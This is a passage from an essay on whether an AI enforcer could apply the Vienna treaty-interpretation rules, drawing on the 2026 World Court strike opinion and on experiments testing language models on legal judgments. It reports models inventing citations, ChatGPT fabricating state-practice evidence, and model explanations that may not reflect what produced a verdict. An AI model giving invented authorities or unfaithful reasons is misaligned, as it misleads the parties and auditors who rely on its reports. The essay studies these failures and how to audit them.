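Next came the supervisory bodies. In a 2010 judgment the Court had given "great weight" to the views of the UN's Human Rights Committee, the body that monitors the civil and political covenant. In paragraph 118 it held that it may do the same for the ILO's bodies, although it need not follow them. Three judges objected for different reasons, according to Emtseva:

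- Judge Dalveer Bhandari, who voted with the majority, preferred "due weight". He thought that the ILO's bodies, which work within a structure of governments, employers and workers, lacked the judicial character of a human rights committee. The weight of each pronouncement should depend on the body's expertise and the degree of consensus behind it.
- Judge Dire Tladi, also in the majority, thought it premature to assign such pronouncements to Article 32. The Court had often relied on them before without deciding where in the Vienna rules they belonged.
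- Tomka denied that the bodies had interpreted the treaty rigorously, and pointed out that states had "repeatedly and persistently contested" their positions. He also thought that the Court had implicitly answered the question about the experts' authority that the ILO had removed from its request.

The Court expressly declined in paragraph 59 to take up the removed question, so Vogt overstates the opinion in claiming that it comprehensively rejected the employers' argument that the bodies had exceeded their mandate. Tomka's complaint still has some force, because an authority that a court gives great weight will matter in practice, whatever its formal mandate.

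Finally, in paragraphs 120 to 137, the Court surveyed regional treaties from Africa, the Arab world, Europe and the Americas. Some protect strikes expressly. The European Convention on Human Rights does not, but its court has read a right to strike into freedom of association.

This evidence is less independent than it looks. The European Court of Human Rights took account of Convention No. 87 and the ILO's interpretation of it in developing its own case law. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights cited the Committee on Freedom of Association. The International Court of Justice then used both courts' decisions to confirm what Convention No. 87 means. A human reader may allow for this overlap without thinking about it, but a program that adds up sources may not. Suppose five bodies endorse a reading, and each endorsement, taken alone, doubles the odds that it is correct. Starting from even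 odds, five independent endorsements give odds of 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or about 97 per cent. If four of the bodies merely followed the first, the odds are only 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. The true figure here lies between the two, because the regional courts were interpreting their own treaties and had their own reasons.

### Where a machine could have gone wrong

A program applying the same rules would have faced the choices below. The last column gives the views of judges who wrote separately.

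| Step and paragraphs | Choice left open | Majority | Other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning and context, 67–71 | Does "activities" reach beyond a union's internal affairs? | Yes, read with Article 10 | Tomka: no. Sebutinde: yes, clearly. |
| Object and purpose, 72–74 | How closely must the right serve the purpose? | It is "in line with" it | Sebutinde: freedom of association needs it to be effective. |
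| Subsequent agreement, 75 | Little, since the parties had made none | Not applicable | |
| Subsequent practice, 76–89 | How many objections prevent agreement? | "A number of" clear ones | The four dissenters relied on the same objections to deny any common understanding. |
| The two covenants, 90–99 | Must they bind every party? | No, if they express a common understanding | The four dissenters: they are separate regimes and do not bind all the parties. |
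| Need for Article 32, 100–103 | Is the meaning clear, and if so, why go on? | Clear, but worth confirming | Sebutinde: too clear to need confirming. |
| Drafting record, 104–111 | Does it show an intention? | Inconclusive | Tomka: it shows that no such right was intended. Xue: it deserved more attention. |
| Practice short of agreement, 112–115 | How much support confirms a reading? | A significant majority | Sebutinde: unnecessary. |
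| Supervisory bodies, 116–119 | How much weight? | "Great weight" | Bhandari: "due weight". Tladi: too early to classify. Tomka: too contested to guide the Court. |
| Regional treaties, 120–137 | Do treaties among some parties help? | Yes, as confirmation | Sebutinde: unnecessary. |

Some mistakes would have been errors of method on almost any reading of the rules. A program might have used the wrong English text of Article 3, or treated the experts' pronouncements as an agreement between states. It might have reported that Saint Lucia endorsed the right to strike, when the Court found only that Saint Lucia had not objected. Or it might have classified the treaty as clear and then used the drafting record to overturn the result, without explaining how a clear text had become doubtful.

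The answer "no" does not belong on that list. Imagine a program that, like the Court, finds that "activities" can cover strikes, but takes "can" as a sign that the word is ambiguous. It leaves out the covenants because they do not bind every party. The Vienna rules then allow it to use the drafting record to determine the meaning, and it gives most weight to the secretariat's remark that the Convention did not relate to the right to strike. It concludes that the Convention does not protect strikes. The program differs from the Court on whether the text is ambiguous, whether the covenants are admissible and how to read the record, but the Vienna rules do not clearly forbid any of its choices. Four judges of the Court reached the same conclusion.

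The answer "yes" would not have been an error either, and the majority had the stronger argument on the text. Article 10 makes defending members' interests the purpose of a union, and it is hard to see why the drafters would have protected only those union activities that affect nobody else. The majority could have stopped there, and its opinion might have been harder to attack if it had not also relied on the covenants.

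An auditor could not have caught a faulty AI enforcer just by comparing its answer with the Court's. A program could reach the Court's answer, "yes", by wrongly treating committee reports as an agreement between states, so the auditor would need to see the steps it took.

### A right without a scope

The Court ended by saying, in paragraph 140, that its conclusion does not determine the "precise content, scope or conditions" of the right to strike. The ILO had not asked about these, and some participants had complained that the question was too narrow because it left them out.

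An enforcer could do little with that answer. Suppose a state requires ten days' notice before any strike, bans strikes in hospitals and imposes a cooling-off period once talks break down. Article 8 obliges unions to respect national law, but the opinion does not settle how far national law may restrict them. The opinion would support a finding of breach against a state that banned all strikes by all workers. For ordinary restrictions like these, the enforcer would have to work out the limits itself or adopt those of the supervisory bodies, whose authority to set them the employers had disputed.

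Bogg finds a few clues in the opinion about which strikes the right covers. The Court's definition of a strike includes slowdowns as well as full stoppages, and both strikes for better terms and strikes to defend existing ones. He infers from the Convention's stated purpose that strikes over working conditions are at the core of the right, and that it also covers some political strikes and strikes in support of other workers. Beyond that, he thinks the opinion leaves national democracies wide latitude.

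Getting the scope of the right wrong would have serious consequences. According to a figure Emtseva cites, 87 per cent of countries violate the right to strike. Any such figure depends on how the right is defined, and the Court did not define it. An enforcer that used a definition as demanding as the one behind that figure might have to act against most of the Convention's parties, while one that accepted whatever national law allowed would act against hardly any.

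Raja (2026), in *UN*, reported that the ILO expected its Governing Body to meet the question of what to do next in November 2026. CEBRI mentions a new convention on the right to strike as one possibility. Governments, employers and workers would then have to negotiate the limits that the 1948 text does not contain.

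## What language models do when given interpretive rules

A program could have reached the World Court's answer on the right to strike while misapplying the Vienna rules, so a test of a legal model has to measure more than right answers. Three properties are easy to confuse. Agreement means the model decides cases as a court did. Consistency means a model repeats its answer, or different models give the same one, when nothing relevant has changed. Faithful use of the method means the model reaches its answer by following the steps the rules prescribe.

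Researchers have fairly often measured whether language models agree with courts and answer consistently, but much less often whether the models faithfully apply the rules they are given. Few of these experiments involve the Vienna rules themselves. A program can score well on agreement and consistency without using any method. If it answered "violation" to every question, it would be perfectly consistent, and it would usually agree with a court that found violations in most of its cases.

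### Tardigrades on the Moon

In 2019 an Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions in a dormant state. Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" of the Moon. Dormant animals can't feed or breed there, which suggests that they do no harm, but they might mislead a later mission that finds them while looking for traces of life.

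The legal scholar Jack Nelson put this question to an early version of ChatGPT in two ways, according to the American Society of International Law's *Large Language Models and the Treaty Interpretation Game*. When he asked it to interpret the treaty as an international lawyer, the analysis was competent but unremarkable. He then told it that it was playing a game in which it used the principles of the Vienna Convention as cards to persuade an audience of judges. The second answer was substantially more persuasive.

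This was one question put to one model. The game prompt also both supplied the rules and set the aim of winning over an audience, and either change might explain the improvement. To separate their effects, a researcher would need to compare four prompts, with the rules only, the aim only, both, and neither. Even then, small changes in wording might affect the results, as Purushothama and colleagues found with insurance policies.

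Nelson's game is a promising way to prepare a government's brief, but much less promising as a way to decide who is right, because a skilled advocate can make a good case for either side. If the game prompt produced one argument that the tardigrades are harmful contamination and another that they are not, and judges found both equally persuasive, the quality of the arguments would not help them choose a reading. Persuasive writing also makes mistakes harder to catch. Persuasiveness still has some value in an enforcer, since a government that loses a dispute will probably comply more readily if it finds the reasons convincing.

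### Good briefs and weak judgments

The best evidence that models can write such briefs comes from the Jessup moot court competition, in which student teams argue an invented dispute before a simulated International Court of Justice. For *GenAI as an International Lawyer*, Charlotin and Ridi (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 write ten complete memorials, the written arguments for one side. The organisers added them to the pool anonymously, and the judges did not know that a machine had written them. The memorials consistently received average to superior scores, and a few came close to full marks.

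The judges were less favorable in their comments, which pointed to factual errors, superficial legal analysis and citations to sources that do not exist. Newer models probably invent fewer citations. Still, the scores show that fluent writing can earn good marks for an argument even when its legal analysis is thin. In a moot court, the opposing team can expose an invented authority, but nobody would be there to argue against an enforcer that relied on one unless the treaty gave the parties a right of reply.

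*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports worse results when several models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam requires candidates to write a judgment. The researchers tailored their prompts to legal work and gave the models access to many precedents, which the human candidates did not have. No model produced a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions. In the written test, every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, although the examining committee thought the style and language were exceptionally good.

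The Jessup and Polish results are compatible because the tasks differ. A Jessup memorial can succeed by developing its best arguments, whereas a judgment in the Polish exam has to identify the applicable provisions and address the arguments on both sides. An enforcer's work is closer to the Polish exam.

### Thirteen cases on freedom of assembly

The most detailed test of whether legal doctrine improves a model's decisions uses a treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 11 protects peaceful assembly, and the European Court of Human Rights applies it in stages. The court first asks whether the article covers the event and whether the state interfered with the event. If so, it asks whether the interference had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society.

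In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) gave models short official summaries of the facts in 13 assembly cases and asked them to write the Court's judgment. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, counting GPT-5 with low and high reasoning effort as two of the seven models.

The experiment had six versions, which differed in the doctrine the model received. In the baseline, the model received only the facts. In the second version, it also received an outline of the Court's test with 16 questions to consider. The other four versions used retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents, here the Court's own guide to Article 11, and adds what it finds to the prompt. The first of these searched for passages resembling the case. The second used a map of the doctrine that linked each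 stage of the test to its questions and precedents. The third gave the model both sets of results side by side. In the fourth, GPT-5 first merged them into a plan for the judgment.

| What the model received | Outcomes matching the Court's | Quality of the judgment (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 73% | 0.64 |
| Facts and an outline of the test | 75% | 0.64 |
| Facts and similar passages from the guide | 80% | 0.68 |
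| Facts and material from the map | 87% | 0.71 |
| Facts and both, side by side | 90% | 0.71 |
| Facts and both, merged into a plan | 96% | 0.78 |

For treaty interpretation, the outline is the most relevant version, because it resembles giving a machine the text of Article 31. The outline raised agreement with the Court by only 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, and did not improve the written judgments. The estimate ranges from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 9, so the outline may have helped a little. The models may also have known the test already. Material about how the Court had applied its test helped much more than the outline did.

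That is discouraging for a new treaty on AI. The European Court has published hundreds of decisions on Article 11, and its staff keep a guide to them. Negotiators could quickly write an outline of the Vienna rules, but there would be no decisions yet on a treaty that nobody had applied.

The merged plan did best. GPT-5 built it by listing the legal questions the case raised, attaching passages and precedents to each, and marking each element of the doctrine as critical, important or routine. The plan contained no verdict, and the final model was told to decide everything itself. But a list of the decisive questions already gives a judge a good deal of help. Under the Vienna rules, the dispute is often about which element is critical. A similar system for treaties would leave that choice to whichever model wrote the plan.

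### What 13 cases can show

The study's 4,914 observations come from running and grading the same 13 cases many times. For any one model, each case is worth 7.7 percentage points, so the best version's gain of 23 points amounts to about three more correct cases. With so few cases, the true gain could plausibly be from about 9 to 36 points.

Results also varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro matched the Court in only 5 of the 13 cases from the facts alone, but in 11 with the merged plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it in all 13 from the facts alone. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort matched it in 11 from the facts alone, but in only 7 after it received passages from the guide.

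Models may also have memorized the judgments. Engel and colleagues chose cases that the Court decided after the training data for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ended, which they say was in 2023. GPT-4o went from 10 correct cases to 13 when it received passages from the guide, but stayed at 10 with the outline. This is some evidence that retrieval works, but the guide dates from 2025 and may discuss some of the 13 judgments, so the retrieved passages could have contained the answers. The merged plan has a similar weakness, because GPT-5 wrote it and had more recent training data.

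The main text does not report how many of the 13 cases were violations, which makes the baseline hard to judge. If ten were, a program that always answered "violation" would score 77 per cent, higher than the average model given only the facts.

The quality scores also call for caution, because other language models did most of the grading and several of them were also among the models tested. They graded legal accuracy, depth, use of precedent and five other criteria. Use of precedent and openness about sources improved most, which is unsurprising because retrieval had given the models precedents and sources to cite. Engel and colleagues also report a composite score that includes retrieval quality and rises more steeply, from 0.48 to 0.70. Under their formula, the composite equals the quality score when a model uses no retrieval, but in their tables it is only three quarters of that score.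 Following the formula would cut the gain from 0.22 to about 0.07.

Agreement with the court is a crude measure when the judges are divided. A program that answered "no" in the strike case would have scored zero, although four judges of the World Court gave the same answer. Engel and colleagues partly allowed for this by having a grading model assess whether a different conclusion was defensible on the limited facts. That assessment may be more useful than the main score for hard treaty cases, but experts in treaty law would need to make it.

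### How interpretive instructions change disagreement

An enforcer also has to be consistent, and different models often apply the same rule differently. He, Nadeem and colleagues tested this in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), using 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. The rules are broad; one, for example, is a duty to minimise threats to humanity. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

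He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, a quantity from information theory that is zero when everyone agrees and highest when opinion splits evenly:

H = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of models that give answer y. Suppose five models decide whether copying a neighbour's grid plans is an "attack". If all five agree, H = 0. If they split four to one, then

H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72.

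When five models split three to two, the entropy of their answers is 0.97. If an instruction to read the treaty narrowly makes all five answer "no", entropy falls to 0. It would also fall to 0 if they all answered "yes", because entropy measures whether the models agree, not whether they are right.

The researchers then repeated the test on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and giving all five models the same interpretive instruction each time. They tried 12 instructions, most of them adapted from the canons American courts use to read statutes. One told the models to read the rule narrowly, much as a textualist judge would, and another to read it broadly, in line with its purpose. Disagreement was at or near its highest for all five rules when the models received no instruction. How much the instructions helped depended on the rule. Many of them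 reduced disagreement over a duty to avoid unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a duty to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings, though to different degrees and with exceptions for particular rules. An enforcer might therefore find more breaches than the parties expected because nobody had told it how broadly to read the rules.

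These results support giving every machine the same interpretive instruction, but they give less support to using Article 31 as that instruction. "Read narrowly" pushes every model in one direction, whereas Article 31 requires the interpreter to consider text and purpose together without specifying how much weight each should get. Each model could comply and still weigh them according to its own leaning. None of the 12 instructions combined competing considerations in this way, so the experiment doesn't show how much agreement Article 31 would produce.

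Rewriting the rules had a larger effect than such small edits might suggest. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues ran one model under each of the 12 instructions to stand in for 12 interpreters, and had another model revise five rules until the interpreters agreed more. The average entropy for the duty to "minimize overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The average would be 0.41 if one of the 12 interpreters dissented in every conversation, and about 0.03 if that happened in only one conversation in 12.

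One revision changed a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture into a duty not to "promote or condone" it, and disagreement fell by about nine tenths. This is probably because interpreters can argue about whether a cake recipe opposes torture, but it clearly does not promote torture. Most of the seven people who checked the revision saw no substantial change in meaning. A lawyer probably would, because the revision replaces a duty to act with a duty to refrain, and one side in a treaty might have refused to make that concession.

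Models can be very consistent when a rule leaves less to interpretation. In an April 2026 lecture, Eric Posner described a test in which human judges and models applied choice-of-law rules, which determine which place's law governs a dispute linked to several places. The models applied the rules with complete consistency and no errors, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

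### Describing a method and using it

Two international lawyers who questioned ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary international law found that a model can describe a legal method correctly without using it. When they asked ChatGPT for its method, it gave the textbook answer that it looked for state practice and for evidence that states regarded the practice as law.

The lawyers then asked for evidence. ChatGPT had listed countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America that supposedly accepted a rule about when states are responsible for the acts of private groups. For all of them, it cited a report on violence against gay and transgender people in Africa, which contained no evidence of those countries' positions. It also said that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a very wide territorial sea, but withdrew the statement when the lawyers pressed for proof.

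The models' answers were often right about whether a rule existed, for example that custom prohibits torture but does not yet prohibit the death penalty. But the lawyers concluded that ChatGPT was simulating the analysis without reviewing any practice. The failed citations are better evidence for this than ChatGPT's output in a separate chat, which described it as predicting likely words from patterns in its training data. That description is weak evidence because ChatGPT could have learned it from articles about language models, just as it had learned the textbook method.

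A current model with a search tool could find and read the documents, which should solve much of this problem. But a model can read a document without being influenced by it when making its decision.

### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

A language model produces its verdict through a very large number of numerical operations, then produces its explanation as further text in the same way. Training can reward an explanation that looks right to a reader, whether or not it matches what produced the verdict. Models also learn legal reasoning largely from published judgments, which contain what Posner calls the "official story". In his lecture, he warned that it is unclear whether the reasons a model gives are the motives for its decisions.

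In the assembly experiment, for example, the prompt required each model to write its conclusion before its legal reasoning. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran without a separate thinking stage, so the reasons they wrote came after the conclusion and could not have caused it. Those reasons may still have described the considerations that led to the conclusion, but nothing in the set-up ensured this.

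The quality of a judgment's reasoning was also only weakly related to whether its result was correct. Engel and colleagues used their composite score to predict which judgments had reached the Court's result. When one correct and one incorrect judgment are picked at random, the correct one has the higher score about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Parties who found an enforcer's opinion well argued would therefore have learned little about whether it was correct.

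This matters for *Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes that an agent write out its legal reasoning before acting. Putting the reasons first is an improvement because they can then influence the decision. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can sometimes read it, but it does not always show what influenced the answer.

### Changing the inputs

An auditor can test a model without relying on the model's explanations by changing one part of a case and seeing whether the decision changes. Posner and Saran (2025) did this in *Judge AI* with a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case. An earlier experiment had given the same appeal to 31 US federal judges in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

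GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and were unaffected by sympathy. Law students had behaved similarly in the earlier experiment, but the professional judges had responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

Posner sees this as both a strength and a weakness. He asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. States choosing an enforcer might well say yes, since they would want a machine that applied the agreed rule however sympathetic the other side seemed. But one simulated appeal with one model is weak evidence, and sympathy for a defendant is only one possible improper influence. A model might ignore it and still favour large states, or the state whose language it handled best. Following precedent is also easier than weighing a treaty's words against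 its purpose.

The same design would suit the Vienna rules. Researchers could write several versions of the grid treaty and its file that differ in one respect, and run each version many times on separately built models. In one version, the preamble might refer to protecting the grids from physical damage instead of from all interference. In another, a statement by only one party could replace a joint statement by all of them.

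Suppose a model classifies the copying of grid plans as an attack in 70 out of 100 runs with the original preamble and in 68 out of 100 with the altered one. Changing the preamble has had almost no effect on the result, even if the model's opinions discuss the treaty's purpose at length in all 200 runs. If presenting the joint statement as only one party's view also changed nothing, the model would be failing to apply a distinction that Article 31(3) requires.

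Such tests can show when an element cited in a model's explanation has no effect on its answer. They are less useful for checking whether the element has the right amount of influence. If altering the preamble reduced the findings of an attack from 70 to 40, the treaty's purpose would clearly have affected the answers, but Article 31 doesn't specify how large that effect should be.

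## Whether the rules constrain an interpreter at all

Some international lawyers doubt that the Vienna rules guide even human judges, in which case a better machine would not help. Applied to an AI enforcer, their doubts support an argument in five steps:

1. Every element of the rules requires an evaluative choice.
2. The rules do not settle those choices.
3. The rules therefore organise the justification of a reading, but do not produce the reading.
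4. An enforcer needs answers that the parties can accept in advance.
5. The rules therefore cannot be the enforcer's procedure.

Much of this is true. The rules don't specify how much weight each element gets, and in 2026 the World Court's judges split ten to four over the same documents. But the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion.

### What the sceptics argue

Myres McDougal, who led the American opposition to the draft rules in Vienna, thought them too rigid. In *The International Law Commission's Draft Articles upon Interpretation* (1967), he accused the Commission of an "impossible, conformity-imposing textuality". He argued that an interpreter who looks for the ordinary meaning merely replaces the parties' understanding of their words with that of a larger community. A bare text, he wrote, also supplies "no criteria for either identifying or organizing principles" of interpretation.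 McDougal wanted interpreters to look for the parties' genuine shared expectations and, where these were vague or incomplete, to fill them in from the basic policies of the international community.

*Vienna Conference on the Law of Treaties* (1968) reproduces the American amendment, which would have told interpreters to consider "all relevant factors" and put most of the materials now in Articles 31 and 32 into one open list, leaving out ordinary meaning. Mortenson thinks McDougal, who argued for the amendment, badly misdescribed the draft, and that a blunt speech by Ian Sinclair of the United Kingdom probably turned the debate against him. Delegates did not want interpreters searching for the parties' will independently of the text. A Soviet writer later complained that the amendment would have let imperialist powers get around the law. McDougal's opponents evidently believed the draft constrained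 interpreters and his list would not.

McDougal still thought that a thorough enough inquiry could find what the parties expected. Martti Koskenniemi is more doubtful in *From Apology to Utopia* (1989), a study of how international lawyers argue, where he describes interpretation as circular. An interpreter looking for the parties' intention can find it only in what they wrote and did. But if the interpreter relies on the text, he or she has to explain why its ordinary meaning binds the parties, and the usual explanation is that they intended it. Each approach depends on the other, so neither can settle a case in which they conflict.

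In the grid treaty, one government might argue that it never agreed to ban the copying of plans. Its neighbour might answer that the word "attack" covers copying, whatever anyone had in mind. They could then swap kinds of argument, with the first government citing everyday usage and the second citing the shared aim in the preamble. Koskenniemi thinks clearer words would not end this, because states want the law to reflect what they have consented to and also to bind other states that would rather not comply.

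More recent writers treat interpretation as a practice of persuasion. *The Province of the Rules of Treaty Interpretation* (Bianchi and Zarbiyev, 2024) describes the rules as a way to justify a reading so that the parties believe it was done competently. It quotes the jurist Joe Verhoeven, who found the rules "very banal" because nobody would propose to read a treaty in bad faith and ignore its words and aims.

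Bianchi and Zarbiyev also borrow an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. Perhaps the pupil took the instruction to mean "add 2 up to 1,000, then 4 up to 2,000". Repeating the instruction will not refute this reading, because every number up to 1,000 fits both versions. Other people call it a mistake because they have all learned to continue the series differently. A model trained on past judgments is in much the same position as the pupil, since many different rules fit any finite set of decisions but give different results in the next case.

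Judges have occasionally admitted that an interpreter's attitude can affect the result. In the 1970s the Home Secretary refused to let a British prisoner named Golder see a solicitor about suing a prison officer for libel. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial but does not mention a right to go to court. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the case first, favoured Golder and remarked, "What one 'finds' in a text often depends on what one is looking for." In 1975 the European Court of Human Rights held by nine votes to three that the guarantee included a right to go to court. Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice disagreed, because he thought governments would not have accepted such a right without express words. He attributed the dispute to a difference of attitude and compared the two sides to "parallel tracks that never meet".

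### Easy questions rarely reach a court

An interpreter can apply some elements of the rules without making an evaluative choice, for example when looking up which language versions of a treaty are authentic or deciding that a bus is a vehicle. The claim that every element requires such a choice seems plausible because lawyers learn interpretation from reported cases, which are a very unusual sample.

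George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained the selection effect in 1984, with ordinary lawsuits in mind. Suppose a claimant thinks it has a probability p of winning an amount J, while the respondent puts the claimant's chances at q. A trial would cost the claimant c and the respondent d. The claimant then expects to gain pJ − c from a trial, and the respondent expects to lose qJ + d. Any settlement between those figures suits them both, so they go to trial only if

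pJ − c > qJ + d, which is the same as (p − q)J > c + d.

If J is 100 and each side would spend 10, the parties litigate only if their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points. When the law is clear, their estimates are close and they settle.

The effect on the sample can be very large. Suppose a treaty raises 1,000 questions of interpretation in a year, and 950 of them have clear answers. If one clear question in 1,000 and one unclear question in five reach a tribunal, it hears about one clear case and ten unclear ones. Unclear questions are 5 per cent of all questions but 91 per cent of the tribunal's cases. International cases also require the respondent's consent, which filters them further, since a government that would plainly lose has little reason to give it.

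A sceptic can reply that a question may be easy only because nobody has yet gained anything by contesting it. The UN Charter's phrase about the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, for example, looks clear until one of them abstains. The sceptic is right that easy questions can become hard, but this doesn't show that they were hard all along.

The selection effect would work differently for an AI enforcer. A machine that monitored all relevant conduct would decide the easy questions too, so most of its verdicts might be uncontroversial. But challenging a verdict might cost almost nothing. With c + d close to zero, a dispute would be worthwhile even if the parties' estimates differed only slightly. Governments could also steer their conduct towards the clauses they knew to be unclear.

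### What professional training adds

The claim that the rules leave the hard choices open is much harder to answer. Miles accepts that interpretation is partly subjective, and regards this as the reason for having rules. In 1949 Hersch Lauterpacht complained that the field was "overgrown with the weed of technical rules of construction", which lawyers cited to support opposite conclusions. Articles 31 and 32 replaced those rules with a short common method. Miles argues that keeping interpretation close to the text does more to preserve the parties' bargain than looking for a general intention behind the text.

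Richard Gardiner defends the rules more modestly and more convincingly. In a passage that Mortenson quotes, he calls them "a loose framework" from which an interpreter selects the elements that matter in the particular case. Such a framework can work if its users have learned to use it in similar ways. International lawyers learn which documents tribunals take seriously, which arguments look strained and how courts have dealt with comparable words. Bianchi and Zarbiyev accept this too, since they think informal conventions limit what an interpreter can respectably do, so that interpretation is never a matter of "anything goes".

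The sceptic replies that the constraint then comes from the profession, which is not uniform. In *The Politics of Treaty Interpretation*, Pauwelyn and Elsig (2013) observe that methods vary widely between tribunals and policy areas, and even within one tribunal over time, although the same rules apply throughout. Koskenniemi uses the term "structural bias" for how an institution can fairly predictably favour outcomes that the law does not compel. A trade tribunal and a human rights court could each be easy to predict and still disagree about the same clause.

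This reply seems right, and it matters more for a programmer than for a judge, who already has the training. A machine cannot get that training from the text of Article 31, which may be one reason why a bare outline of the legal test helped the models so little in the freedom-of-assembly experiment. The machine would have to learn the habits of some part of the profession, and somebody would have to choose which part.

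Training also cannot recover an agreement that the negotiators never reached. Klabbers (2025), in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, argues that the Convention's drafters pictured a treaty as a contract, such as a sale by one state to another. That picture suits simple bargains, but Klabbers thinks more complicated treaties mostly record disagreement, a description he takes from Philip Allott. A treaty that regulated AI development for decades would probably be one of the complicated ones.

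### Ruling answers out

A procedure can constrain an interpreter without selecting a single answer. In the grid treaty, the Vienna rules exclude a reading of "attack" that leaves out blowing up a substation, and a reading that includes a diplomatic protest. They leave both the narrow and the broad reading open. An enforcer that could reliably exclude such readings could condemn conduct that is a breach on both remaining readings and permit conduct that is lawful on both. It could not rule on the copied plans, because the two readings differ on them.

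The rules also affect how an interpreter may use the evidence. Under McDougal's open list, the drafting record would have had the same standing as the text in the World Court's 2026 opinion. The employers' best evidence was in that record, and the majority could not have used it only to confirm a meaning reached by other means. The employers might still have lost, but the Court would have had to write a different opinion. *Cash value of the rules of treaty interpretation* asks whether a world without the rules would differ in practice from this one, and in this case it probably would.

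Sceptics can reasonably reply that the rules excluded only readings of "attack" that no government would have defended anyway, and that skilled lawyers get around an exclusion when it matters. Mortenson quotes Kenneth Vandevelde's account of how courts probably treat a negotiating record. They read it whether or not the text seems clear. If it supports their first impression, they call the text clear and cite the record as confirmation. If it contradicts that impression, they can change their minds and still cite the record under Article 32, so the opinion appears to follow the rules in either case.

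Klabbers adds that it is generally difficult to accuse anyone of wrongful interpretation, and that no one has ever been held responsible for misinterpreting a treaty. The second point is weaker evidence than it seems, because a state that acts on a misreading breaches one of the treaty's other rules, and a tribunal finds that breach instead. Klabbers acknowledges this overlap. In the whaling case, for example, Japan lost because its permits fell outside Article VIII, and the Court did not need to find separately that Japan had misinterpreted the treaty.

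The rules can be useful even if they only organise justification. Djeffal, in *How Post-Positivism Sheds Light on Treaty Interpretation*, treats justification as the function of the Vienna rule and praises the rule for it. Having to justify a result in public limits human judges, because some opinions "won't write", as American judges say when a result is very hard to justify in writing.

A language model can nearly always write an opinion that justifies a given result. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that experiments have shown models can produce persuasive legal prose without legal reasoning, so fluent prose no longer guarantees anything about how the writer reached the result. A duty to give reasons may therefore constrain a machine much less than it constrains a judge, unless someone tests whether the reasons affected the decision.

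### Accepting a tribunal without knowing its answer

States often agree to accept decisions they cannot predict, since they would hardly need a tribunal if they could predict every answer. William Bishop wrote in a 1967 editorial in the *American Journal of International Law*, *"Law of Treaties" Issue of the Journal*, that disputes over interpretation suit third-party settlement particularly well. He thought the more serious legal problems arose when a state wanted to escape a treaty altogether. States that agree to third-party settlement accept in advance a decision-maker, a procedure and some limits on the decision-maker's power. They could accept an AI enforcer on the same basis.

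A sceptic would answer that human tribunals are easier for states to accept. States help choose the judges, and their lawyers can see a judge's doubts emerge at a hearing and respond to them. The World Court also cannot enforce its own judgments, so governments have time to negotiate after a bad one. An AI enforcer might apply a bad reading immediately in hundreds of cases. These are serious objections, but most concern the power given to the enforcer, whether human or AI. States would probably also resist a panel of human commissioners who could cut off a country's computing access overnight.

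If a machine enforced a treaty and its rulings were more predictable than a court's, agreement could be harder to reach, though it would also be more honest. Two governments that disagree about a clause may both sign a treaty because each thinks it would probably win in court. If they had copies of the machine, each could test the disputed clause before signing. The government that was going to lose would then refuse to sign or demand different wording.

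The five-step argument fails as a proof because an enforcer does not need answers that the parties can foresee, only a decision-maker that they have agreed to trust. But the sceptics are largely right about contested clauses. Parties that adopt the Vienna rules for those clauses are choosing an interpreter as much as a method. If the interpreter is a machine, they need to know whose habits of interpretation it has learned.

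### A prediction has no authority

On this objection, states and the bodies they empower settle what a treaty means, so a machine that perfectly predicts their decisions has still not interpreted anything. If a model had predicted in April 2026 that the World Court would find a right to strike in Convention No. 87, it would have been correct, but no government would have regarded the question as settled by that prediction.

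Bianchi and Zarbiyev develop the idea from Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty, who claims that words mean what he chooses and that the only question is "which is to be master". They argue that a reading's influence depends on who offers it and on whether others accept that speaker as entitled to deference, but they do not conclude that the powerful can make words mean anything. The World Court has much of this authority. In investment disputes, an award may carry more weight because of its arbitrators' individual reputations.

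The Vienna rules do not specify who may interpret a treaty. According to Klabbers, there is "no limit as to who can interpret", although some readings carry more authority than others. The rules themselves give no one's reading special force. The parties could sign a treaty giving the enforcer formal authority, but they could not make officials and judges elsewhere respect its readings, because such deference comes in degrees and depends on the audience. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare language models with consumer surveys in trademark cases, an empirical method that courts eventually accepted.

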